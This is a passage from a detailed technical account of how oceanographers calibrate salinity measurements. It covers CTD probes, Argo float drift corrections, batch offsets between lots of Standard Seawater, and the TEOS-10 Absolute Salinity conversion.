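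The label's uncertainty hardly matters for a single reading. Combining the salinometer's uncertainty of 0.0022 with the label's 0.0004 gives √(0.0022² + 0.0004²), or 0.00224. But a cruise may produce thousands of readings, and averaging them reduces random errors but not an error in the label.

The probe that a ship lowers on a cable is called a CTD because it measures conductivity, temperature and depth. Filling a CTD with bottled seawater is inconvenient, so technicians calibrate it in a stirred bath of seawater at a steady temperature. They measure the bath's salinity with a salinometer, then calculate its conductivity from the salinity and temperature, using the equations of the 1978 scale in reverse. After repeating this at several temperatures, they fit a curve that converts the probe's signal into conductivity.

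The calibrated probe takes on any error in the salinometer reading, and the bath adds new ones. Conductivity rises by more than 2% per degree, so an error of 0.001 °C in the bath temperature is equivalent to an error of about 0.0009 in salinity. The bath is also at atmospheric pressure, but the probe may work under several hundred atmospheres, which compress its measuring cell and change its response.

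Crews therefore check the probe again at sea against bottled samples, which they take in a well-mixed layer along with a separate temperature reading. They correct the probe if the results differ. Seitz and colleagues identify two weaknesses in this check: laboratories run their salinometers at different temperatures, and samples wait for varying lengths of time before measurement. Thierry, Cabanes and colleagues (2025), in *Intercomparison of Extended-Depth SBE41CP, SBE61, and RBRargo|deep6k CTDs for Deep-Argo Application*, put the uncertainty of a CTD calibrated this way at 0.003.

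### Floats that rarely come back

The international Argo programme had nearly 3,800 floats at sea in 2023. A standard float mostly drifts at depth. About every ten days it measures temperature and salinity while rising from about 2,000 metres to the surface, then sends the data by satellite. The sensor maker quotes an initial accuracy equivalent to 0.0035 in salinity, but the float may then work for years while its sensor gets dirty or deteriorates. Ships recover floats when they have the chance, but *Argo salinity* (Wong, Gilson and Cabanes, 2023) describes such recoveries as infrequent, so for most floats the chain of calibrations ends at launch.

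*Argo Quality Control Manual for CTD and Trajectory Data* (Wong, Keeley and Carval, 2025) sets out two stages in which Argo's data centres check new data. Automatic tests catch obvious faults straight away. A slower review, called delayed mode, checks for drift and usually takes 12 to 18 months, because a trend only becomes clear over many profiles.

The review depends on parts of the deep ocean where water of a given temperature has nearly the same salinity over a wide area and for many years. Software picks the ten temperature levels at which the float's salinity readings have varied least, usually more than 1,000 metres down. It uses temperature levels instead of fixed depths because layers of water move up and down. The software then estimates what the salinity should be on each level at the float's position, using two collections of nearby measurements, one from ships' CTDs and one from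 Argo floats that reviewers have judged good without adjustment.

Next the software finds the factor by which to multiply the float's conductivity to best match those estimates. If the float reads 0.012 too salty on all ten levels, the factor is about 0.9997. A single profile can be misleading if the float passed through an eddy, so the software fits a series of straight lines through the factors from successive profiles. A statistical penalty on each extra line keeps the fit from following every small fluctuation. The correction applies to the whole profile, from the deep water to the surface.

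A human reviewer decides whether to accept the proposed adjustment to a float's salinity reading. Each group that operates floats has its own reviewers, who share software and a manual but must still use their judgement. Argo keeps the original reading next to the adjusted one in the same file, so later reviewers can revise the decision.

### The salty drift

In the programme's early years, the usual problem was sensors that read too fresh. Floats spent 6 to 18 hours at the surface sending each profile by satellite, and dirt got into their sensors. In 2001 and 2002, about 28% of profiles needed correction for this. A faster satellite link, introduced in 2005, cut the time at the surface to about half an hour, and the problem became less common.

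From about 2015, more and more sensors drifted the other way. Profiles with a correctable salty drift peaked at about 17% of the annual total in 2017 and 2018. Nearly all the affected sensors came from Sea-Bird Scientific, which supplied most of the fleet. In a preliminary note that Argo (2018) published in March of that year, Sea-Bird said the urethane that seals the conductivity cell might be the cause. But it considered an earlier urethane problem solved by autumn 2014, and its other instruments had shown no unusual drift when they came back for calibration.

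The strongest early evidence that the sensors were at fault was that the drift varied with their serial numbers. According to Argo (2021), more than half the sensors in some manufacturing batches had drifted by the end of their second year at sea. Floats from different batches measure the same oceans, so a real change in the water could not depend on a serial number. Tests on recovered floats later confirmed the cause, a seal that broke down and let water into the cell (OSTST, *Argo and Sea level science*, 2023). Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing at the end of 2018 and recalled one batch in 2021, and abrupt drift became much rarer in the newer sensors. Wong and colleagues caution that most other causes of salty drift are still unknown.

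About 90% of correctable drifts, salty or fresh, are below 0.03. A sensor that is off by more than 0.05 usually has damage that no single factor can correct, and reviewers mark its data as bad. By April 2022, they had judged 54% of all profiles good without correction, corrected about 14%, and rejected about 12%. The remaining 20% had not yet been reviewed.

Even small sensor drifts matter in a global average. Wong and colleagues describe a comparison of five data products that used Argo measurements to calculate the ocean's mean salinity. Four showed an increase after 2015 that was probably false, because they included data not yet corrected for sensor drift. The fifth, which had stricter quality control, showed no such increase. Such errors probably also explain part of a growing mismatch between satellite measurements of sea level and estimates based on Argo data.

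### What remains after adjustment

Argo gives the uncertainty of its adjusted salinities as about 0.01. Wong and colleagues say that this number comes from experience, not from a formal uncertainty calculation like the one for K15. To test it, they compared adjusted profiles with the nearest ship measurement within three degrees of the float and 15 years of the profile. Only about a fifth of the profiles had such a match. The average difference was 0.0003, and about 64% of the differences were within 0.01.

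The average difference was bound to be fairly small, because reviewers had used the same collection of ship data to adjust the floats. The standard deviation of 0.017 is more informative, although it includes real differences between waters that may be hundreds of kilometres and many years apart. It comes mainly from a minority of very large differences, which were most common in the western Indian Ocean, the subtropical Atlantic and some coastal waters, where salinity varies more or ships have taken fewer measurements.

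### Three sensors on one float

Argo is now extending its measurements to the sea floor, where changes are smaller and the target accuracy is 0.002. Thierry and colleagues tested the three available types of sensor by mounting two or three on the same float. Sensors that rise through the same water at the same time should give the same salinity, so ocean variation cancels from the comparison, much as salinometer bias cancels from K15. The team launched four such floats near the Canary Islands in 2020 and 2022, within 500 metres of a point where a ship had just taken a carefully calibrated profile.

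All nine working conductivity sensors had an error that changed with pressure. In the two Sea-Bird models, the error shifted by about 0.002 in the fresh direction between 2,000 and 4,000 metres. In the sensors from the Canadian company RBR, it changed by 0.0016 to 0.0029 for every 1,000 metres, even though RBR had calibrated them under pressure. The RBR sensors also calculated square roots imprecisely when they converted conductivity to salinity. Near a salinity of 35, this caused an error of about 0.002, as large as the target itself.

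After using the ship's profile to remove the pressure effect, the team found that two of the nine sensors still had significant offsets. One read 0.012 too fresh. The other read 0.010 too salty, probably because someone had left a piece of plastic on the float during calibration. Once the team had corrected these offsets too, the sensors on each float agreed to within 0.004 below 500 metres. Nearer the surface they differed by up to 0.01, because the team had fitted the pressure corrections to deeper water.

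Two sensors can share an error, so agreement to within 0.004 does not show that they are accurate to 0.004. Thierry and colleagues put the uncertainty of the correction method at 0.004, twice the target. They also had unusually good conditions, with a ship's profile at launch and a very stable relation between temperature and salinity in that part of the deep Atlantic.

### Mistaking a change in the ocean for drift

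The adjustment method assumes that the deep water has stayed the same since the reference measurements. Suppose a float measures

F = S(t) + d,

where S(t) is the true salinity today and d is the sensor's drift. If the reference measurements date from an earlier time t₀, the apparent drift is

F − S(t₀) = d + [S(t) − S(t₀)].

Subtracting this from the float's reading leaves S(t₀), the salinity at the time of the reference measurements. The correction therefore removes any change in the ocean's salinity since then, along with the drift.

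It can even create a false change elsewhere. If a deep layer has become fresher by 0.01, a perfect sensor will read 0.01 below the reference. A reviewer who takes this for drift will raise the whole profile by about 0.01, which hides the change at depth and makes unchanged water near the surface appear to have become saltier.

The danger is real because deep water changes. The deep western Mediterranean has become warmer and saltier since the 1950s, and the dense water that sinks around Antarctica has become fresher. Reviewers try to avoid the problem by using levels where salinity varies least and by adding recent ship measurements to the reference collection about once a year. A 2016 software change also allowed for more year-to-year variation. These steps work best when a sensor drifts suddenly, for example because its seal has failed, since the deep ocean rarely changes so fast. They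 work much less well when a sensor drifts as slowly as the ocean changes.

Reviewers can also leave small discrepancies uncorrected. Thierry and colleagues corrected only the two offsets above 0.004 and left the other seven sensors unchanged. This keeps a real salinity change of 0.003 in the data, but it also keeps a sensor drift of 0.003. Every threshold has this trade-off, because the comparison gives only the sum of real change and drift.

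Wong and colleagues found that adjusted floats in the equatorial Pacific and Atlantic and in the far south were still slightly fresher than the ship measurements. They suspected small sensor errors that reviewers had missed, partly because those deep waters change little over a decade. This is plausible, but it assumes, as the adjustment does, that the deep water is stable. The reference can also be wrong. In *Accuracy and long-term stability assessment of inductive conductivity cell measurements*, Nezlin, Dever and colleagues (2020) found that imperfect reference data explained one of their results better than sensor drift did.

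A change that appears on many floats at once is more likely to be real, provided that their sensors do not share a fault. Sensors can easily share one when most come from a single manufacturer, as with the salty drift. Dever (2024) calls a choice of manufacturers critical for avoiding a single point of failure. However, a second supplier does not guarantee a steady supply of good sensors. In 2025, Argo relayed a request from RBR to stop deploying the company's 2,000-metre sensors because some of their ceramic parts could fail.

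The collection of trusted floats carries a similar risk. If reviewers accept a float because it agrees with old ship data, and then use it to judge newer floats, the old data still influence the result, even though the reference looks recent. New ship measurements avoid this because their calibration goes back to Standard Seawater and does not depend on past conditions in the deep ocean. Thierry and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to make sensors that meet the target without correction, so that Argo can keep the ship measurements for independent checks.

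## Checking one batch of Standard Seawater against another

Ship measurements can serve as an independent check on floats only if Standard Seawater stays the same from one batch to the next. OSIL makes one or two batches a year. A ship that returns to the same spot ten years later carries a different batch, so an error in either batch's label can look like a change in the ocean.

The simplest test is to measure an old batch and a new one on the same salinometer. In September 2020 the Japan Agency for Marine-Earth Science and Technology (JAMSTEC) tried this with leftover batches going back to 1969. Uchida, Oe and Wakita (2025), in *History of Batch-to-Batch Comparative Studies*, report that water stored for more than 20 years in sealed glass ampoules differed from its expected salinity by as much as 0.08. They saw what looked like flakes of glass in the water and crystals on the inner walls.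 Measuring such old water is little help in checking its original label, so oceanographers have to connect a batch from 1980 to one from 2020 through the batches made in between.

### Joining the comparisons

Suppose a laboratory calibrates its salinometer with batch A, measures batch B, and gets a salinity 0.0010 above the one on B's label. Some years later, when A has expired, another laboratory calibrates with B and finds that batch C reads 0.0004 below its label. Relative to A, C is then 0.0010 − 0.0004 = 0.0006 above its label. This difference is C's batch offset, and adding it to each salinity corrects data calibrated with C. A positive offset means the water was saltier than its label, so a salinometer set to the label read too low.

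Real experiments have several batches in common and never agree perfectly on them. In *The Latest Batch-to-batch Difference Table of Standard Seawater*, Kawano, Aoyama and colleagues (2006) combined eleven experiments done between 1999 and 2005 at JAMSTEC and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. They adjusted each experiment's results by a single constant, choosing the constants by least squares so that results for the same batch agreed as closely as possible. A batch's offset is the median of its adjusted results. Batch P137, for example, appeared in ten of the experiments, with adjusted results between −0.0020 and −0.0013 and a median of −0.0017.

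Comparing batches gives only differences, so someone has to choose a zero point. In 1980 Mantyla, who compiled the first long table, used batch P79 because the laboratories that developed the 1978 scale had used it to set the concentration of the potassium chloride solution. In 1987 Mantyla switched to the average of P91 to P102, the first batches with a conductivity ratio on the label. Kawano and colleagues proposed the average of P130 to P145 instead, because those batches agreed with one another much better. This change raised every offset by 0.0013, so P137's went from −0.0017 to −0.0004.

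The zero is a convention, much like the value of 32.4356 in the definition of the scale. Kawano and colleagues say that their numbers are not errors relative to a "true" salinity. Moving the zero doesn't change the difference between two corrected cruises, as long as both corrections come from the same table.

### Sixty years of comparisons

In 1964 Park first checked whether Standard Seawater was a reliable standard for conductivity, testing eleven batches, the oldest from 1937. Poisson tested seven more in 1975. Both found that some batches conducted better than their certified chlorinity implied. The Joint Panel then sent 26 batches to four laboratories. Salinity calculated from conductivity differed from salinity calculated from chlorinity by 0.0018 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0020. The laboratories also measured density, pH, silicate and dissolved organic carbon, but none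 of these explained the differences.

Mantyla's first table combined new measurements with ten earlier experiments and covered P29 to P84. Mantyla later extended it to P102, Aoyama and co-workers to P129, Kawano's group to P145, and Uchida and co-workers to P163 in 2020. Uchida (2024) published a re-evaluated version.

The offsets are much less scattered from P91 onward. Among the earlier batches they have a standard deviation of about 0.0018, mainly because the labels gave only chlorinity. For P130 to P145 the standard deviation is 0.0003, close to the smallest step a salinometer can display (0.0002). Later batches have been a little less uniform, and an inconsistency of about ±0.001 remains, more than twice the uncertainty that the 2007 budget gives for a new label.

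The offsets have also fallen by about 0.0025 over 40 years. Four batches dated March 1983 have offsets between 0.0021 and 0.0025, while P164 has one of −0.0005. Salinities measured using the 1983 batches are about 0.002 too low on the common scale, so unchanged water will seem saltier when measured using a later batch. Kawano and colleagues warn that this false increase can appear when people compare data calibrated with pre-1990 batches to data calibrated with post-1995 batches.

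A laboratory with its own stock of seawater can sometimes see a mismatch between batches directly. The sensor maker Sea-Bird bottles seawater from a drum, 360 bottles at a time, and uses up each lot in about a month. When it switched its salinometer from batch P150 to P151, this water showed an inconsistency of 0.0013 between the two, all of which the offset table accounts for. The *Standard Seawater Batch Offset Table*, a page at the University of British Columbia, offers the corrections "as-is" and warns that their use has no official endorsement.

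### The disagreement over P130 to P144

Bacon and colleagues measured stored samples of batches P130 to P144 against fresh potassium chloride solutions for up to 282 weeks after manufacture and found no significant change. The conductivity ratios changed by between −0.00002 and +0.00003. A line fitted to all the data rose by 0.000003 a year, or about 0.0001 in salinity, but explained only 12% of the variance.

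That seemed to contradict the laboratories that kept finding offsets. Kawano's group had blamed the salt, reporting in 2005 that potassium chloride from different high-purity lots gave solutions whose conductivities differed by the equivalent of 0.0012 in salinity. Bacon and colleagues replied that Kawano's group had heated its salt without melting it, and that the Standard Seawater used in the test, batch P132, might have drifted. Bacon's group had seen no drift in its own stock of P132, and suggested that transport made the difference. Its samples had moved a few tens of metres at most, while other people's had travelled by forklift, ship and aircraft, sloshing in ampoules laid on their sides. The group admitted that it had no evidence for this.

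Uchida and co-workers gave a simpler explanation in 2020. They compared the offset table for batches P130 to P144 with Bacon's data, and neither showed a change between batches larger than 0.0004. Bacon and colleagues had happened to study an unusually consistent run, so their result was correct but provided little evidence about the rest of the table.

Uchida, Oe and Wakita then analysed older recalibrations of P120 to P129 along with Bacon's. They assumed that batches measured on the same day shared a potassium chloride solution, which let them separate errors in the solution from errors in the labels. The solutions were made from the written recipe at the top of the chain, but they still varied by about 0.001 in all, roughly as much as the labels. After they corrected for this, the offsets matched the table with a standard deviation of 0.0003. Most offsets since P91 therefore seem to date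 from the original calibration.

### A standard that ages

An offset table gives each batch one number. If the water changes in storage, its offset at time t is

δ(t) = δ₀ + a(t),

where δ₀ is the error in the original label and a(t) is the change since then. A fixed correction is right only if a(t) is negligible or if everyone used the batch at the same age.

Bacon, Snaith and Yelland (2000), in *An evaluation of some recent batches of IAPSO standard seawater*, had already called fixed offsets inappropriate for this reason. They followed ten batches through seven cruises between 1991 and 1997. Several batches were used on more than one cruise, so they could see changes over months and years. They proposed a separate history for each batch, from which a user could find the correction for the date of measurement.

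Part of Bacon, Snaith and Yelland's case came from comparing offsets measured from different zeros. They had found batch P128 to be 0.0015 to 0.0020 saltier than its label at 25 months old, whereas Aoyama's table gave it an offset of only 0.0001. They supposed that Aoyama's group had measured the batch when it was new, but it had been 22 months old. Kawano and colleagues pointed out that Aoyama's zero was the average of P91 to P102, while Bacon, Snaith and Yelland had compared P128 with P132, which has an offset of −0.0017 on Aoyama's zero. Relative to P132, P128 has an offset of 0.0001 + 0.0017 = 0.0018, near the middle of the range they found.

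They may still have been right about P128, because both groups measured it at nearly the same age. Its average offset across three recalibrations in its first eight months is 0.0005 on the current zero, compared with 0.0014 in the table. The difference would fit a gain of 0.0009 during storage.

P145 is a clearer case. Two laboratories measured it in the spring of 2005 and found it within 0.0002 of its label. In 2006 it was 0.0010 below the label, and in 2020 it was 0.0011 below. It had dropped within its three-year shelf life and then barely changed, so no single offset can be right for data from both early 2005 and 2006.

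Storage has improved since about 2000, when OSIL replaced soda-glass ampoules with bottles of higher-quality borosilicate glass. Water kept for decades in ampoules tended to become saltier. In the 2020 test, batches in bottles stayed within 0.0012 of their expected salinity for up to 20 years, and most were within 0.0003. The main exceptions were P146 to P150, which became fresher by roughly 0.0005 per decade.

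Chemistry is only a partial explanation. The bottled water loses dissolved inorganic carbon, which could lower its salinity by 0.0014 in 15 years, and P147's salinity fell by about that much. But P138, P141 and P144 contained even less carbon when JAMSTEC analysed them, and their salinities had not fallen.

### What the corrections achieve

The World Ocean Circulation Experiment (WOCE), a global survey carried out mostly in the 1990s, provides a good test of the offset table. Where the tracks of two cruises crossed, both should have found the same salinity in the deep water. At 105 such crossings, the table's corrections reduced the standard deviation of the differences from 0.0020 to 0.0017. Since the variances of independent errors add, the part removed has a standard deviation of √(0.0020² − 0.0017²), or about 0.001. Most of the disagreement between cruises evidently had other causes.

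The corrections don't help everywhere. At 14 crossover points in the Indian Ocean, they increased the average difference from 0.0012 to 0.0015. Gouretski and Jancke compared 299 pairs of cruises, found an improvement only when both cruises belonged to WOCE (from 0.0019 to 0.0015), and concluded that fixed corrections had no appreciable effect. Kawano and colleagues answered that WOCE ships had all collected and measured samples by the same procedure, while on other cruises differences in technique were large enough to hide the batch effect. That is a reasonable defence of the table, but it also means that the corrections help little with older or less careful data.

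Where the data are good, correcting for batch offsets can remove features that make no physical sense. Ships surveyed one long line in the North Pacific in two parts, the southern in 1991 and the northern in 1993. When another ship repeated the line in 2001, the change in deep salinity since the first survey showed a jump at about 34°N, where the two parts met. The 1991 survey used a batch with an offset of 0.0007, and the other two used batches with offsets of −0.0009. Correcting for the 0.0016 difference reduced the jump to a plausible size.

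The corrections matter most for slow changes. Uchida and co-workers analysed 36 CTD profiles taken over two decades at station K2, in the north-western Pacific. After correcting the profiles, they found that the deep water had become fresher by 0.0006 ± 0.0001 grams per kilogram per decade. They could hardly have detected so small a trend without the corrections. The offsets fell by 0.0025 in 40 years, or about 0.0006 per decade, which makes uncorrected salinities drift upward. On average, the changing labels could therefore have cancelled a freshening of this size.

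### Using the sea floor to find a bad reading

The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) compares each new batch with the previous one during its regular cruises. The results normally agree with the offset table, but in 2017 the difference between P159 and P160 differed from the table's value by 0.0011. The comparison alone could not show which of the two batches caused the discrepancy.

Uchida, Oe and Wakita settled the matter with water from near the sea floor at 40°N, 165°E, which JMA had sampled on several cruises. They used the deep ocean as a natural reference for calibration, an idea that goes back to a 1986 paper by Saunders.

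| Year | Batch | Salinity using the label | Salinity after batch correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | P155 | 34.6886 | 34.6887 |
| 2016 | P157 | 34.6896 | 34.6888 |
| 2017 | P159 | 34.6894 | 34.6890 |
| 2020 | P162 | 34.6897 | 34.6892 |
| 2021 | P163 | 34.6897 | 34.6891 |

JMA had calibrated the 2017 samples with P159, and their corrected salinity fits the other years. If P159 had been wrong by 0.0011, the 2017 values would have stood out, so the bad readings must have come from P160. P160 gave normal readings when JMA used it again in 2018, so only the bottles on the 2017 cruise seem to have been low, and nobody knows why.

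Like the method for adjusting floats, this check assumes that deep water stays the same. The assumption is safer here because the check looks for a jump of 0.001 in a single year. Five cruises are too few to establish a slow trend in either direction. The corrected values rise by 0.0004 in seven years, which is only two steps on a salinometer, whereas a freshening like the one at K2, nearly 900 kilometres away, would have lowered them by about as much.

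### How errors grow along the chain

Each link between old and new batches adds uncertainty. Seitz and colleagues estimate how much, starting from an uncertainty of 0.002 for any one salinometer result. To bring an old result onto a newer scale, one needs a key batch that appears in both the old experiment and the new one. The correction is the difference between the two results for the key batch, each of which is uncertain by 0.002. Adding the uncertainty of the old result itself gives

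u₁² = 0.002² + 0.002² + 0.002² = 3 × 0.002².

Every further link requires another two results for another key batch, which adds 2 × 0.002². After N links the uncertainty is

u_N = √(2N + 1) × 0.002.

For a batch that is 50 years old, the chain needs 25 links if Standard Seawater is reliable for two years, and the uncertainty is √51 × 0.002, or about 0.014. If it is reliable for five years, the chain needs ten links, and the uncertainty is √21 × 0.002, or about 0.009. Both uncertainties are several times larger than the whole fall in the offsets since 1980.

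They are probably too pessimistic for the actual table, because it is based on measurements of several bottles of each batch, and the experiments usually had more than one batch in common. Seitz and colleagues note that other values can replace 0.002. With 0.0003, a typical spread for bottles of the same batch, the formula gives 0.0021 for 25 links and 0.0014 for ten. The fall of 0.0025 is larger than either, but not by much.

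The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel, but ageing can bias every comparison in the same direction. Suppose that each batch gains 0.0001 a year in storage and that laboratories always compare a new batch with one two years older. The older batch is now 0.0002 saltier than when it entered the table, so the new one appears 0.0002 too fresh. After 20 links, covering 40 years, the newest offset is too low by 0.004. A steady gain in storage would look like a steady fall in the offsets, and readers could not detect the mistake from the table alone.

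The labels of P91 to P113, which gave chlorinity as well as the conductivity ratio, provide some evidence that most of the observed fall is real. Salinity calculated from the ratio was on average 0.0017 lower than salinity calculated from chlorinity, and applying the batch offsets reduces this gap to 0.0003. Since the chlorinities do not depend on the chain of comparisons, this supports the large positive offsets of the early batches. The same check is not possible for later batches, because OSIL stopped printing chlorinity after P113.

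### A second seawater

If a reference water stayed stable for decades, laboratories could compare every new batch with the same lot and would not need the chain. JAMSTEC is developing Multiparametric Standard Seawater (MSSW) for this purpose with the Japanese company KANSO. The water comes from a depth of 400 metres in Suruga Bay, on Japan's Pacific coast. KANSO seals it in aluminium bottles with plastic inner caps and no air space, so that it cannot react with glass and hardly any gas or water vapour can escape.

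Over seven years, Uchida and co-workers measured one lot of MSSW on salinometers calibrated with eight batches of Standard Seawater. The standard deviation of the results was 0.00036, and correcting for the batch offsets reduced this to 0.00026. In January 2022 JAMSTEC set aside 330 bottles of a new lot, which it hopes to use for the next two decades.

But *Development of multiparametric standard seawater (MSSW)* (Uchida, Murata and colleagues, 2025) reports that the measured salinity of MSSW has tended to fall by 0.00015 a year. The paper describes finding the cause as urgent, and one possible cause it gives is that Standard Seawater is becoming saltier at the same rate. That would be 0.0015 per decade, two and a half times the freshening at K2. A salinometer calibrated with water that is saltier than its label reads too low, so this drift, if uncorrected, would make an unchanging ocean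 seem to freshen.

The other evidence doesn't clearly show that Standard Seawater is the one changing. The batch offsets have fallen over the long term, so newer batches are fresher relative to their labels, and the bottled batches with a known drift have also become fresher. MSSW might be changing, since its dissolved oxygen also falls for a few years after bottling. But a chain of comparisons distorted by ageing could produce both the falling offsets and the fall in MSSW's measured salinity. Comparing the two waters shows only that their salinities are diverging, so oceanographers need a measurement that depends on neither, such as density, to find out which one is changing.

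## Seawater whose salts differ from the standard

Errors in the labels of Standard Seawater shift salinities by at most two or three thousandths. Differences in salt composition cause errors up to ten times larger in the open ocean. Better calibration cannot remove these errors, because the 1978 formula treats every sample as North Atlantic water.

The *TEOS-10 Manual* (Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission (IOC), 2011) explains this with a thought experiment. If one replaces a little of the pure water in a sample with the same mass of silicate, the conductivity hardly changes, because most dissolved silicate carries no electric charge. The Practical Salinity therefore hardly changes either, even though the sample now contains more dissolved material and is denser. If one then replaces the silicate with an equal mass of table salt, the dissolved mass stays the same but the Practical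 Salinity rises.

The differences are small but measurable. *A global algorithm for estimating Absolute Salinity* (McDougall, Jackett and colleagues, 2012) compares the water on the two sides of Panama at a depth of about 2,000 metres. The Pacific water has roughly 150 micromoles more silicate per kilogram than the Atlantic water. That is about 0.014 grams of silicic acid per kilogram, seven times the 0.002 accuracy of shipboard Practical Salinity measurements.

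Besides silicate, the remains of organisms that sink, decay and dissolve in the deep ocean add nitrate, carbon and calcium. Most of this material consists of ions, which conduct electricity, but less well than the same mass of sea salt. Practical Salinity therefore includes only some of the added material. The error is largest in the deep North Pacific, whose water has been away from the surface longest. It depends on where the water came from, much as an automated grader's error may depend on which AI system wrote the answer.

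### What oceanographers knew in the 1970s

The people who designed the 1978 scale knew about the problem. Brewer and Bradshaw (1975), in *The effect of the non-ideal composition of sea water on salinity and density*, had calculated how the extra alkalinity, carbon dioxide and silica in deep water would affect the relation between conductivity, salinity and density. (Alkalinity is the water's capacity to neutralise acid, which comes mainly from dissolved carbonates.)

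Their result holds up well. McDougall and colleagues give a newer formula of the same kind for the salinity that a conductivity measurement misses, in grams per kilogram:

δS = 55.6 ΔTA + 4.7 ΔDIC + 38.9 NO₃ + 50.7 Si(OH)₄.

ΔTA and ΔDIC are the sample's excess alkalinity and dissolved inorganic carbon relative to Standard Seawater. The other two terms are its nitrate and silicate. All four are in moles per kilogram. The table applies both sets of coefficients to an invented sample of deep Pacific water. The 1975 coefficients include a 1976 correction.

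| Component | Excess (millimoles per kg) | 1975 coefficients (g/kg) | Newer coefficients (g/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkalinity | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Inorganic carbon | 0.30 | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Nitrate | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Silicate | 0.17 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Total | | 0.018 | 0.020 |

The two versions disagree about the carbon, even about its sign, but their totals differ by only 0.002.

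The Joint Panel nevertheless decided to treat all seawater as if it were Standard Seawater. *An historical perspective on the development of the Thermodynamic Equation of Seawater* (Pawlowicz, McDougall and colleagues, 2012) explains why this seemed reasonable. Good titrations were accurate to about 0.02, and oceanographers expected conductivity to improve this only to about 0.01, so the composition error was barely larger than the measurement error. The composition error also changed so slowly across an ocean that it would cancel from density differences within a typical survey of a few hundred kilometres. Correcting it would have required carbon measurements, which were scarce and unreliable.

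The first two arguments no longer held by the 1990s. Ships in the World Ocean Circulation Experiment measured Practical Salinity to about 0.002. They also crossed entire ocean basins, so the composition error no longer cancelled. Early calculations showed that correcting it would change the north–south density gradient below 1,000 metres by more than 10% in 60% of the North Pacific. Oceanographers use such gradients to calculate currents.

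### The 2010 standard

In 2005 the Scientific Committee on Oceanic Research (SCOR) and IAPSO set up Working Group 127 to revise the equations for seawater. The group produced the Thermodynamic Equation of Seawater – 2010 (TEOS-10), which IOC adopted in June 2009. TEOS-10 is a single mathematical function of temperature, pressure and Absolute Salinity, from which users can derive density, heat content, the speed of sound and other properties.

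Conductivity is still the practical way to measure salinity at sea, so users of TEOS-10 start from Practical Salinity and convert it in two steps. First they treat the sample as Standard Seawater and calculate its *Reference Salinity*, in grams per kilogram:

S_R = (35.16504 / 35) × S_P.

The numerator comes from a fixed list of the ions and molecules in Standard Seawater, which specifies their exact proportions. At a Practical Salinity of 35, their masses add up to 35.16504 grams per kilogram. The old scale was lower mainly because Knudsen's group lost volatile material when it dried its samples. The conversion raises every salinity by about 0.5%, wherever the water came from.

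The mass of salt in the standard is less certain than the seven digits suggest. Wright, Pawlowicz and colleagues (2011), in *Absolute Salinity, "Density Salinity" and the Reference-Composition Salinity Scale*, cite an analysis that found 2.702 ± 0.022 grams of sulfate per kilogram in Standard Seawater. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the total would be 35.111 grams of salt per kilogram instead of 35.165. The total is therefore uncertain by about 0.05 grams per kilogram, which is 25 times the precision of a good Practical Salinity measurement.

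Wright and colleagues still want the number to stay fixed, even if chemists find a better one. An error in the number has almost no effect on the differences between salinities, as with the potassium chloride concentration that the Joint Panel fixed in 1978. But anyone who missed the announcement of a revision could mistake it for a change in the ocean. The few people who need the best estimate of the total mass of salt can multiply by a correction factor.

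The second step allows for the sample's own composition by adding the *Absolute Salinity Anomaly*:

S_A = S_R + δS_A.

For Standard Seawater the anomaly is zero. For other water, someone has to measure or estimate it.

### Finding the anomaly from density

No practical method exists for measuring the total mass of dissolved material in seawater of arbitrary composition, so oceanographers use density instead. They rely on an approximation called Millero's rule, by which the density of a salt solution depends mainly on how much dissolved material it contains and only slightly on what the material is. As Feistel, Weinreben and colleagues explain in *Density and Absolute Salinity of the Baltic Sea 2006–2009* (2010), oceanographers therefore take a sample to have the same salinity as Standard Seawater of equal density at the same temperature and pressure.

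A laboratory first measures the sample's Practical Salinity, then its density at 25 °C and atmospheric pressure in a vibrating-tube densimeter, an instrument in which denser water makes a small tube vibrate more slowly. Next it calculates the density that Standard Seawater of the same Practical Salinity would have. At 25 °C, one more gram of sea salt per kilogram raises the density by 0.7519 kilograms per cubic metre, so

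δS_A = (measured density − calculated density) / 0.7519.

One of McDougall and colleagues' samples came from about 3,800 metres down in the Southern Ocean, south of Tasmania. Its Practical Salinity was 34.732, which gives a Reference Salinity of

34.732 × 35.16504 / 35 = 34.8958 g/kg.

The measured density was 0.0064 kilograms per cubic metre higher than the calculated one. Dividing by 0.7519 gives an anomaly of 0.0085, and the Absolute Salinity is

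34.8958 + 0.0085 = 34.9043 g/kg.

Most of the difference between 34.732 and 34.904 comes from the change of scale, which is the same for all seawater. The composition of this sample accounts for only 0.0085, but that is about four times the precision of the Practical Salinity.

The method is designed to give the correct density, but it gives the mass only approximately. A mole of silicic acid weighs about 96 grams, but its coefficient in the newer formula is only 50.7 because a gram of it raises the density about half as much as a gram of sea salt does. Pawlowicz, Wright and Millero (2011), in *The effects of biogeochemical processes on oceanic conductivity/salinity/density relationships*, confirm that anomalies calculated from the mass of the constituents are somewhat larger than those calculated from density. According to Wright and colleagues, the different definitions of salinity give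 values that differ by around 0.01 grams per kilogram in the North Pacific.

TEOS-10 uses the density version, also known as Density Salinity, and calls it Absolute Salinity. The name is a little misleading because the quantity is no longer exactly the mass of dissolved material, so someone who wants to know how much salt the ocean contains needs a different number. But most oceanographers want salinity to calculate density, and the choice suits that use.

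### From 811 samples to the world ocean

Few research ships carry a densimeter, so McDougall and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the anomaly from a sample's position alone. They had density measurements of 811 samples from about 100 places in every ocean except the Arctic.

Earlier studies compared the anomaly with silicate, nitrate, alkalinity and carbon dioxide, and found that silicate predicted it best. Silicate makes up a good part of the missing material and tends to increase along with the other constituents. Oceanographers had also measured silicate far more often than alkalinity or carbon, so a detailed atlas of it already existed.

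A single straight line through all 811 samples gave a standard error of 0.0054 grams per kilogram. But most of the North Pacific samples lay above the line and most of the Southern Ocean samples below it. The team then fitted the oceans separately. South of 30°S, the anomaly is 74.884 times the silicate concentration in moles per kilogram. In the Pacific north of that latitude, the factor increases steadily towards the north:

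δS_A = 74.884 × [1 + 0.3622 (λ/30 + 1)] × silicate,

where λ is the latitude in degrees, negative in the south. At 50°N the factor is 147.2, so water with 170 micromoles of silicate per kilogram has an anomaly of 0.025. The same amount of silicate in the Southern Ocean gives only 0.013. Silicate is itself a proxy here, for all the material that conductivity misses, and its relation to that material varies from one ocean to another.

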